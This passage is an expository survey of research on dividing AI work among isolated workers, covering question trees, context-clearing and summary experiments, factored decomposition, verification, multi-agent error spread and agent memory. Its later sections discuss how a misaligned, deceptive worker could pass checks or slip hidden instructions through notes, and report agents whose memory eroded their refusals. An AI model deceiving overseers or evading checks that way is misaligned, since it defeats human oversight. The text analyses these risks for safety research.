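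One way to do this without overwriting is to divide the tape at the head. Each worker receives the current state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the left and right parts of the tape. In the run above, the third worker has to write a 0 and move left. It opens the left part and finds the 1 that the second worker wrote, followed by a pointer to everything further left. It then creates a new right part from its own 0 and a pointer to the old right part, and asks the fourth worker to continue in state G with the symbol 1. All the old objects still exist, and the final answer is the same as with the dictionary.

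Overwriting therefore doesn't let the workers compute any new functions, but it does change which workers can influence which others. With the dictionary, the second worker's 1 reached the fourth worker without the third seeing it. With pointers, the third worker reads the 1 and passes it on, so it could have noticed that something was wrong. But as in Patchwork, workers can forward a pointer without reading what it points to, so a symbol written a thousand cells away could still pass them unnoticed. With the dictionary, a worker can read or change any cell whose address it can name, whether or not another worker has passed it on.

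Immutability also requires more writes and more storage. In a 20-level tree of a million items, changing one item creates about 20 new objects, because every object on the path to it needs a new version, whereas overwriting the item takes one write. A million changes would create about 20 million objects, which take up space until someone deletes the ones that are no longer needed.

### Question trees and complexity classes

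Whether a problem is computable doesn't depend on how much time or memory it takes to solve. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time and memory they need grow with the length of the input. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) uses this classification to compare several alignment schemes, including question trees.

He modelled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. The human can consult an AI model, which is trained to give the answer that the human would give with its help. A scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for each one, the human has a strategy that makes any perfectly trained model answer correctly.

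| Class | Yes-or-no problems it contains | Design shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those solvable in polynomial time | A model that imitates the human working alone |
| PSPACE | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Trees without pointers, in the first post |
| EXP | Those solvable in exponential time | Trees without pointers, in the follow-up |
| R | All those that some program always answers correctly | Trees with pointers |

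In the first proof for trees without pointers, each call performs one step of a Turing machine and passes the whole tape to the next call as text. The tape has to stay short enough for the human to copy, so the proof covers only problems in PSPACE.

Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids passing the tape. A worker can ask, "What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is under the head?" It gets the answer by asking three questions about step i − 1: the state and symbol under the head, the symbol to the left, and the symbol to the right. Workers answer questions about other cells in a similar way, until they get back to step 0, where the answer is known. Even an enormous step number is short to write down, since 2^100 has only 31 digits.

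This proof limits the length of each question but not the number of questions. In a plain tree, a run of 100 steps would take more than 2^100 calls, or about 10^30, because the same questions recur in different branches. Only about 10,000 of the questions are distinct, so a shared cache of answers would remove nearly all the work.

With pointers, the human no longer has to copy the tape, so the tape's length doesn't matter and the scheme reaches R. Hubinger calls this version strong HCH, but his proof needs only pointers to text, not the shared external memory that Zhu included under the same name. The proof therefore supports Ought's remark that workers don't need to overwrite anything.

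These results assume that the model is perfectly trained, that it can use unlimited computation, and that every call in the tree is exactly right. Hubinger notes that the human would trust the answer because the model is optimal, but might not be able to check it. The results are also lower bounds, so a scheme may do more than he proved. A commenter on the post argued that no physical machine could behave like the perfectly trained model on such hard problems, so safety arguments about that model might not apply to anything people can build. Hubinger described the proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory.

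Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) reached a similar result for language models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their model can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context, which returns only the answer. If each context has room for S tokens, the model can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in S. With S growing polynomially in the size of the input, this covers Hubinger's EXP. An agent that works in a single context and summarises it whenever it fills up can solve only problems that need at most about S units of memory. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context does better.

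On this account, isolated workers in a tree can do more than one agent that keeps summarising itself. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a parent's context waits in storage while its child works, and the tree may be exponentially deep, so the system as a whole may keep vastly more text than the single agent. Yang and colleagues call the advantage strict, but nobody has proved that exponential time solves more problems than the corresponding amount of memory, although most complexity theorists expect it does. Recursion also doesn't help a worker find a fact in a document too long for it to read, unless the worker can retrieve the right passage.

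### One continuing agent

Meta-execution and strong HCH let a parent consult the same child repeatedly. A serious objection is that the child could then do all the reasoning as a single agent. In Christiano's training scheme, the child would be a model that had learned to imitate a whole tree, so it might be more capable than the person asking. The person could give it the contract, ask whether it is safe to sign, and reply "continue" to every message while the child read the clauses, weighed them and wrote the conclusion. Although the system would still allow people to divide questions, they would not be doing so, and a safety argument based on small, separate steps would no longer apply.

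Each follow-up question makes the system more capable but its steps less separate. Designers could tell people not to ask any; otherwise, someone would have to decide how many to allow.

Ought's versioned agents answer part of the objection. The "continuing agent" is a chain of workspaces, and a different person can answer each message, so it has no memory beyond what is on the page. The parent can also return to an earlier version. For example, it could ask about termination both in the version that has already discussed payments and in the version from before that discussion, then compare the answers. To keep the steps small, however, designers would still have to limit the number of follow-ups or the amount of text that one version can leave for the next.

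Universality can't settle whether to divide work among isolated workers or give it to one long-running agent, because Schuurmans's system combines the two. Each call gets a short prompt and keeps no memory of earlier calls, but the system as a whole continues a single line of work for as long as it runs. Yang and colleagues' result gives some reason to keep dividing questions, since a single bounded context probably can't solve every problem that a tree of calls can. But the extra problems may take exponential time, so this is a weak reason to divide a task like reviewing a contract.

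### Checking the steps

Workers with a shared memory and a long-running agent are equivalent in which functions they can compute. For each function, there are prompts and initial memory contents that let the workers compute it. This doesn't establish what fifteen workers with a shared glossary will do with a contract. Schuurmans had to search for prompts that made one model follow 29 simple rules, and workers with ordinary instructions won't become a universal computer by accident.

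The result isn't very reassuring either, because steps that are individually harmless can carry out any program. A reviewer could confirm that a worker in state A read a 0, wrote a 0, moved right and chose state B, and still not know whether the machine was sorting a list or guessing a password. There is no general shortcut for finding out, since Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop.

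People can still inspect each step, because the prompts, replies and memory changes are all text. Schuurmans could also test every prompt his workers might receive, because there were only 29. A contract worker with a full window of 4,096 tokens could receive any of up to 2^69,632 contexts, so its developers can test only a tiny sample in advance and must rely on inspecting the steps after they have run.

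That examination needs a separate log of the store's history, because the dictionary contains only the latest value of each cell. Once another worker had changed the 1 in cell 43, nobody could work out from the dictionary why the fourth worker had stayed in state G.

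## Experiments in which workers share only notes

In Schuurmans's construction, fixed rules determined exactly what each worker left for the next. On an ordinary task, no one can specify in advance what the next worker will need, so each worker has to decide what to pass on. Researchers have tested how well this works, first with people and later with language models. In these experiments, each worker starts fresh, receives some text and leaves some for the next.

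### People passing on notes

In Ought's Relay experiments, a series of people worked on the same puzzle for 10 minutes each. Participants had a Google document and a code editor in the browser, and they left their notes for the next person. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Unlike in Mosaic, nobody had to split the problem into sub-questions.

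The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems. That is ten minutes per attempt, so an attempt was evidently one person's turn. The average problem received about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work. The participants solved four of the problems.

Part of the trouble was the handover. A group does better if each person makes a small contribution and leaves the next one in a better position, but participants tended to need several attempts to learn this. They also couldn't be confident in a program inherited from strangers, and earlier participants sometimes introduced bugs. Someone with ten minutes probably can't both check the inherited code and build on it.

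Some participants also lacked the skill to solve these puzzles, even without the handovers. Ought reports no comparison with people who worked on the same puzzles for 70 minutes without interruption, so we can't tell from the result of four out of 40 how much the handovers hurt performance.

Ought thought it helped when people spent part of their turn tidying the notes and restating the problem more simply. Tests for parts of the program and a list showing which tasks were ready to start also seemed useful. But Ought called the experiments exploratory and didn't claim to have learned anything substantial about strategy. It then moved to regular teams and added a chat for discussing strategies. This probably makes handovers easier, but it also lets participants share information outside the notes.

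### Clearing a model's context every few thousand tokens

Language models allow a cleaner test, because a program can empty a model's context completely and repeat the same problem hundreds of times. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, did this with Delethink. Their main model was R1-Distill 1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reasons at length in writing before it answers. Normally all of that reasoning stays in the context until the end. Delethink divides it among several workers:

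1. The first worker sees the question and writes up to 8K tokens of reasoning (about 8,000).
2. If it hasn't finished, a program clears the context. The new prompt contains the question, the first 100 tokens of the first worker's reasoning and the last 4K tokens.
3. The next worker reads this prompt and writes up to 4K more tokens. The program then clears the context again, and so on until a worker finishes or the fifth worker runs out of room.

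If each worker has room for C tokens of reasoning, including a carryover of m tokens, then I workers can write

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

tokens in total. Here that is 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K, although no worker has much more than 8K tokens of reasoning in its context.

The program also discards the key-value cache at each boundary, so only text passes to the next worker. The program selects this text itself, always taking the end of what the last worker wrote. Suppose the first worker establishes, 1,000 tokens in, that some number must be even. The second worker won't receive this unless the first repeats it in the second half of its text. The second must then repeat it for the third, because a worker that fills its 4K tokens passes on exactly those tokens.

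The 100 early tokens are an exception because every later worker reads them exactly as the first worker wrote them. Aghajohari and colleagues keep these tokens because they may contain planning.

The researchers then trained the model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt received one point for a correct answer within the budget and zero otherwise. Training reinforced the text of all the workers in a successful attempt, so the model could learn to leave useful material near the end of a chunk without anyone specifying what to leave.

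For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with 24K tokens of uninterrupted reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the Delethink model scored 31% and the comparison model 29%, according to *More Affordable Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When both models could write up to 128K tokens, the scores were 35% and 30%. Delethink also did better on two other mathematics competitions and matched or slightly beat the comparison model on PhD-level science questions and programming tasks. A model trained with only 8K tokens of uninterrupted reasoning did 5.5% worse than Delethink, so the extra reasoning after the first chunk was useful.

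The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a lead of two percentage points is less than one problem, even if the researchers averaged over many attempts at each. In the abstract of the conference version of *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) claim only that the two methods perform equally well on benchmarks, though in the body they still report that Delethink was ahead after equal numbers of training steps. Even equal performance is striking, because it means up to four clearings did no measurable harm.

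The trained model also worked with far more context clearings than it was trained on. It needed up to 140K tokens to solve some AIME problems. Each worker after the first writes 4K tokens, so reaching 140K takes 34 workers. The last worker has access to nothing the first 32 wrote except the 100 early tokens and whatever later workers repeated.

This approach can save developers money, since the computation needed for uninterrupted reasoning grows roughly with the square of its length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for about 96K tokens on average would take one H100 chip 27 months with uninterrupted reasoning and 7 months with Delethink.

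### How much the next worker needs

Most of this ability was there before the training. The R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did about as well with clearing as without it, although nobody had trained or instructed them to work that way. Aghajohari and colleagues varied the carryover in these models from 1K to 7K tokens, keeping the chunks at 8K and adjusting the number of workers so that the total stayed at about 44K. Accuracy hardly changed, so 1K tokens, a page or two of text, was enough.

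Qwen3 30B-A3B did better with larger carryovers on mathematics and programming. The researchers point out that its developers trained it with a much longer context window and that it reasons for longer on these tasks. With chunks of 4K tokens, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also gained from a larger carryover on most tests.

The largest model they tried was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. With 16K-token chunks, GPT-OSS nearly matched its uninterrupted performance, and Qwen3 matched or exceeded its own. With 8K-token chunks, both fell behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 questions with clearing and 159 without, while Qwen3 solved 138 either way. On each of two AIME math exams, GPT-OSS solved one problem fewer with clearing. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to train models of this size, so they don't know whether training would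 help these models as it helped the small one. In the conference version, Aghajohari and colleagues limit their claim of no lost performance to models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

Two methods with equal totals can also solve different questions. Of the GPQA questions that Qwen3 solved with clearing, without it, or both, it solved about 77% both ways, about 11% only with clearing and about 11% only without. Some of this difference may be chance, since two runs of the same method would probably differ too.

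With very short chunks (2K tokens, with a 1K-token carryover), the R1-Distill models almost never finished within the budget. Aghajohari and colleagues think the repeated resets favour continuing over concluding. Training improved the 1.5B model's results with 2K chunks, but they stayed below those with 4K or 8K chunks.

The resets also hide how much work has already been done. This can be useful, because a model that would normally stop too early may keep going. The model trained on uninterrupted reasoning gained nearly 4% when the researchers ran it with clearing, without further training. But a worker also has little basis for deciding when to stop if it has no information about how many workers came before it.

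The researchers chose crosswords as a hard case because a solver must keep track of every word found so far. With clearing, the untrained models did about as well as usual on 7×7 grids but worse on 14×14 grids. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the grid and entries may be too large for the carryover. The letters alone should fit, since a 14×14 grid has 196 squares and takes fewer than 1,000 bits to record, while a 4K-token carryover can hold up to about 70,000 bits. A solver also needs to remember candidate words and dead ends, which take more space. But part of the problem is probably that a model that isn't warned of the next clearing has no reason to copy out the grid just before it. Training might fix that, but the researchers didn't test it on crosswords.

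They accept that the method can't work for tasks that depend on finding details anywhere in a long text. Delethink keeps the question in every prompt, which is practical only because the question is short. If the contract from the earlier example were too long to include in every prompt, a clause that only the first worker had read would be lost unless the workers kept copying it into their notes.

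### Learned summaries

Workers can also write a summary for their successors instead of passing on the end of their reasoning. *InftyThink* (2025) trained models to do this by imitation. It cut long pieces of reasoning into segments, had a larger model summarise each segment, and trained the models on the result. Each later worker receives only the question and the latest summary.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, added reinforcement learning. The model decides for itself when to stop and summarise, for up to five rounds in training. If the final answer is correct, every round gets the same credit, including a first round that did nothing except write a good summary. The scores after training were:

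| Model | Test | Uninterrupted reasoning | Reasoning with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 38.8% | 50.9% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 29.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The smaller model gained a lot, and the larger one gained only a point or two. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the smaller model's gain. It did write more with summaries, about 20,000 tokens per problem compared with 14,500 without them. But when Yan and colleagues also rewarded it for using fewer rounds, it wrote only about 10,700 tokens and still beat uninterrupted reasoning on average, by 50.6% to 47.3%.

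They also report higher scores than Delethink throughout training, using the same starting model and problems. But they had first trained their model on 114,000 worked examples, a stage Delethink doesn't need, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summaries.

A summary can preserve an early result that the last 4K tokens would miss, but it can leave out something important. Yan and colleagues warn that one poor early summary can ruin all the reasoning that follows. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they tried replacing the model's summaries with those of another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised the small model's AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards.

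So the trained model had learned to write summaries that suited its own later rounds better than a competent outsider's did. Its summaries may have contained more relevant mathematics, or the model may have developed wording that helps its later rounds but would mean less to a human reader. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Passing on only the position

MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, needed much less memory. The rules determine the order of the disks on each peg, so listing which of the three pegs each disk is on fully describes the position. There are 3^20 possible positions, or about 3.5 billion, and 32 bits can identify any of them. Because the strategy was fixed in advance, no worker had to explain a plan to the next.

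MAKER also checked the work before every handover. Meyerson and colleagues took a vote on each move and discarded replies that showed general signs of being unreliable. They argue that without such error correction a model will almost certainly fail at a long enough task, because it occasionally gets even obvious steps wrong. Relay participants had no such protection against bugs they inherited. Delethink and *InftyThink+* don't check the text at each boundary either, although a later worker may notice a mistake and correct it.

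### What clearing the context leaves in place

The results with Delethink suggest that short contexts alone would not stop a model from pursuing something long and complicated. Delethink's workers continued one line of reasoning through dozens of context clearings, with no memory except a few thousand tokens of text. Workers in a question tree could presumably do the same if they could leave each other notes of that length.

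All these experiments measured whether the workers solved the problem. None checked the notes for unwanted plans or tested whether a human reader could spot one. The reinforcement learning rewarded whatever text helped later workers reach a correct answer, whether or not a person could follow it.

Strictly limiting the carryover is an unreliable safeguard. The R1-Distill models kept their accuracy with 1K tokens, but an instruction like "don't mention the liability clause" takes only about ten tokens. A limit tight enough to exclude such a message would also exclude most useful notes. MAKER could avoid this problem because the rules of the puzzle define exactly what the next worker needs to know, but a contract review has no such rules.

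## Experiments comparing separate and shared contexts

Researchers have run the same task with separate contexts and with a shared one to find out what changes when workers see more. A shared context often helps biases and mistakes spread, but it can also give a worker information it needs.

### One context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared separate and shared contexts using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The goal was for the model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, since inspecting small steps is of little use if something else produced the answer.

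One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model split up such questions in two ways:

- In chain-of-thought decomposition, one context held everything. The model asked itself when The Shins formed, answered 1996, asked the same about Paramore, answered 2004, and then chose "yes".
- In factored decomposition, one call wrote the sub-questions, and a separate call answered each of them without seeing the original question. A final call received the original question with all the sub-questions and answers.

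The researchers also tested ordinary chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in one context without writing sub-questions.

They measured faithfulness in three ways. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer, which would suggest it hadn't needed the rest. They put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there and checked whether the answer changed. They also introduced a bias, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The model didn't mention these biases in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy meant the reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer.

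| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means the model relied on more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
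| Change in accuracy when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Separate contexts made the most difference when the user suggested a wrong answer. The workers who answered the sub-questions usually didn't see the suggestion, so it couldn't influence them directly. But the worker who wrote the sub-questions and the one who gave the final answer both saw it, which probably explains the remaining loss of 9.2 points. The bias towards A had little effect on any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the small gain to noise.

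Writing sub-questions within a single context raised sensitivity to inserted mistakes from 9.6% to 28.7%, and separating the contexts added only another five points. If an answer depends on the reasoning, people can learn from inspecting that reasoning, but one wrong step is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with answering them in one context, or about 46 of the 1,200 test questions. When the model answered directly after seeing some examples, without reasoning, it scored 79.7%. Separate contexts kept only about a third of ordinary chain of thought's gain over that score. One likely reason is that some sub-questions made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a sub-question unchanged and again got no useful answer.

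These results come from one model and four sets of multiple-choice questions. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried factored decomposition on newer models, using questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material, although the text doesn't include that information.

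Luo and colleagues measured the correlation between each detail's effect on the answer and how often the explanation credited that detail, with 1 being a perfect match. With separate contexts, the correlation rose from 0.780 to 0.825 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.622 to 0.717 for Gemma-4-12B. The sample had only 100 questions, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped widely. The baseline was the models' normal behaviour rather than sub-questions in one context, so even a real gain might come from using sub-questions and not from separating their contexts.

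In Qwen3.5-27B, factored decomposition didn't reduce the number of details that influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation. The worker that writes the sub-questions still reads the whole question, and could write one like "Is it harder to prepare a talk if you use a wheelchair?" The workers that answer the sub-questions would then receive the bias as part of their instructions.

Luo and colleagues had more success when they deleted every detail the model hadn't credited in its first explanation and asked again in a fresh context. This reduced the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 in the same model, but didn't reduce it in Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations varied more between runs. At least in the larger model, controlling what entered the context helped more than adding contexts.

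### Checking a draft without seeing it

Separate contexts can also stop a model from repeating its own mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, write questions to check its facts, answer them and revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answers Chicago.

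The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. Only about 17% of the names it put in such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. It could often produce the information needed to correct a mistake, and the experiments tested whether it would still do so when the mistake was in its context.

| Version | What the model sees when it answers a checking question | Correct names in lists by birthplace | Correct names in lists by Wikipedia category | Factual accuracy score for biographies |
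|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and the earlier checks | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | The checking questions, but not the draft | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | Only that question | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a cross-check | Only that question; another call then compares the answer with the draft | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved the results on all three tasks. Hiding the checks from one another as well made no consistent difference. Each list task had only 55 or 56 questions, so the gaps between the two-step and factored versions could easily be noise. The improvement in the birthplace lists came mainly from deleting names. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

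A mistake can still get into a separate context through the wording of the question. When the factored version was tested on the Wikipedia lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes-or-no questions, true or false. In the contract example, a parent that asks "The price can't rise, can it?" loses part of the benefit of a fresh worker.

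The cross-check raised the biography score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.9 for moving from the joint version to the factored one. The call that does the cross-check sees both the draft and the independent answer, so isolation is useful while the workers form their answers, but a later call has to compare those answers. In a question tree, the parent does this comparison.

### Do newer models still repeat their mistakes?

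Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a much simpler task to test whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. The model receives a dictionary that maps words to numbers. Each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

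Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the drop. Even with an error-free history, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the context also contributed. Larger models were no less affected by their earlier errors.

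Earlier mistakes did not, however, affect models that reason before each reply. This weakens one argument for fresh contexts, since many current models work this way. But the task was addition, where a model can recompute each step from the dictionary. A colleague's plausible reading of a contract clause is harder to check, and the experiment didn't test how reasoning models would treat one.

Extra text can also interfere with what a worker is tracking. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text while Qwen3 models kept a written counter, which they read back and updated at every step. The blocks disrupted the counter far more than they disrupted the processing of the current item.

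### Teams that share their work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, the agents communicate only with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. In a peer team, the agents read and challenge each other's work directly. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct communication between the other agents.

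| Arrangement | Average success | Contradictions | Omitted context | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Peer | 47.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | – | – | 12.4% |

Peer teams contradicted themselves less and left out less than independent teams, so reading each other's work seems to help agents catch problems. But centralised teams, which most resemble a question tree, did slightly better than peer teams on both measures and succeeded about as often, even though their workers exchanged nothing directly. The poor results of independent teams are therefore mainly evidence against combining answers without comparing them first.

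Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on text in the execution logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how much more often teams failed. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% (about 1.2 times as often), and centralised teams 53.7%. The amplification estimate had no significant effect of its own on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

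The results show little sign that sharing prevented duplicated work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between agents' work was 0.50 in peer teams, 0.48 in independent teams and 0.41 in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues describe this measure both as the similarity of the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did, so peers who had come to agree might appear to have duplicated work.

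The case for shared context is stronger when each step depends on the one before. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, peer teams 33.2%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Centralised teams did better on financial analysis, where agents could study news and company filings separately, scoring 63.1% against 34.9% for single agents.

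The experiment gave teams and single agents the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens per task on average, so teams had fewer tokens left for reasoning after exchanging messages. It used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, which suggests that stronger models would gain less from teams on the same tasks.

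### When errors are correlated

Comparing answers works best when the workers make different mistakes. Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If all three copy their answer from a shared draft that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and the parent learns nothing from their agreement. If they copy the draft in half of the cases and work independently in the others, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

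Correlation has a different effect when workers answer different questions and the result depends on all of them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses this case for *n* workers, each wrong with probability *p*, and a parent that notices a share *d* of their errors. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

If the eight workers who read the contract's clauses each have a 2% error rate, the result is wrong 14.9% of the time when nobody checks and 3.9% when the parents catch three-quarters of the errors. If all the errors instead come from a shared glossary that is wrong 2% of the time, the result is wrong only 2% of the time, even without checking. But when the glossary is wrong, all eight answers are wrong in a consistent way, so the parents have no contradiction to notice. A shared store can therefore make failures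 rarer but harder to detect.

Kim and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on how much sharing context makes agents' errors correlated. Very high overlap between agents was associated with slightly lower success, but the correlation was weak (−0.136). Separate contexts don't guarantee independent errors, since agents that run the same model have learned the same misconceptions.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used logs from three kinds of team to predict which agents would make errors. Information about the exchange between two agents helped to predict the receiver's errors even when the sender's answer was correct. The receiver can presumably misread a true statement or apply it to the wrong question.

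Predictions of this kind are still rough. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) estimated how far errors would spread through a system from the way individual agents responded to them. Across ten subject areas, the predicted ranking agreed fairly well with the measured one (average correlation 0.81), but the predicted amounts were sometimes far off.

Measuring how errors spread is difficult when agents discuss each other's work. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the researchers had given the booking agent the wrong destination. If another agent pointed this out, its message mentioned the wrong destination, and the automatic judge could count that as a new error. Studies that score messages this way may record a successful correction as a mistake that spread, which would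 make sharing context look worse than it is.

### Errors that someone intends

The errors in all these experiments were either honest mistakes or planted by the researchers. Most of the tasks were short, and none tested a store that later tasks would read. A misaligned worker, one that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, could write its text to pass the checks. To hide a price rise, for example, it might cite a real clause but misstate a detail that no other worker had a reason to look up.

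Asking the checking questions in fresh contexts might not expose a deceptive model either. The method worked for Hillary Clinton's birthplace because the model gave the right answer when it couldn't see its draft. A deceptive model could give the same false answer in every context without passing messages between them. Separate contexts would stop the workers from copying one another, but the parent would still receive several matching answers from the same unreliable model.

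## Experiments on memory that lasts across tasks

An agent with long-term memory saves something after each task and reads part of it back in later ones. This can go wrong in three ways. The agent can apply a true note to the wrong task, for example by leaving clauses out of a report because the client likes short emails. It can believe a false note. Or, even if the notes are all accurate, they can gradually change the agent's habits, for example if many of them record that a quick approval pleased the client.

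### How one task reaches the next

Memory systems differ, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a common cycle of forming memories, merging them into the existing store and retrieving them. For an agent that reviews contracts, the cycle would run roughly like this:

1. After a review, the system saves a record of the agent's actions and the result. A language model may also extract short statements or lessons, such as "The client accepts liability caps."
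2. The system merges the new entries with the old ones, and may rewrite or delete some. It often indexes each entry by an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program find texts with similar meanings.
3. When the next contract arrives, the system retrieves the few entries closest in meaning to the new request and adds them to the agent's context.
4. The agent does the review, and the system saves a record of it, which starts the cycle again.

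An earlier task can change a later one by adding a memory entry, causing the system to overwrite an older entry, or taking one of the few retrieval slots from another entry. No parent handles any of this, so the tasks fail the isolation test.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the cycle formally. Before task k, the store holds records M_k and lessons S_k. The agent's context is

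C_k = R(τ_k, M_k ∪ S_k, B),

where R retrieves entries relevant to the task τ_k, up to a budget B. The agent then takes a series of actions e_k with an outcome y_k, and the system adds them to the records:

M_{k+1} = M_k ∪ {(τ_k, e_k, y_k)}.

Since e_k depends on C_k, each new record can contain traces of old entries. Suppose an agent follows a faulty lesson and skips the definitions section in ten reviews. Deleting the lesson leaves the ten records, and a model that extracts lessons from them may produce the same one again. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but acknowledge that these don't establish cause.

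### Changed habits

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary work can make an agent less safe. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them in its context, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers compared the strategies with no memory at all, so the effect might come from what the strategies recommended or from having any block of coding advice in the context.

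They also tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a history of past actions and ratings, then a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote these histories, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary histories would have this effect.

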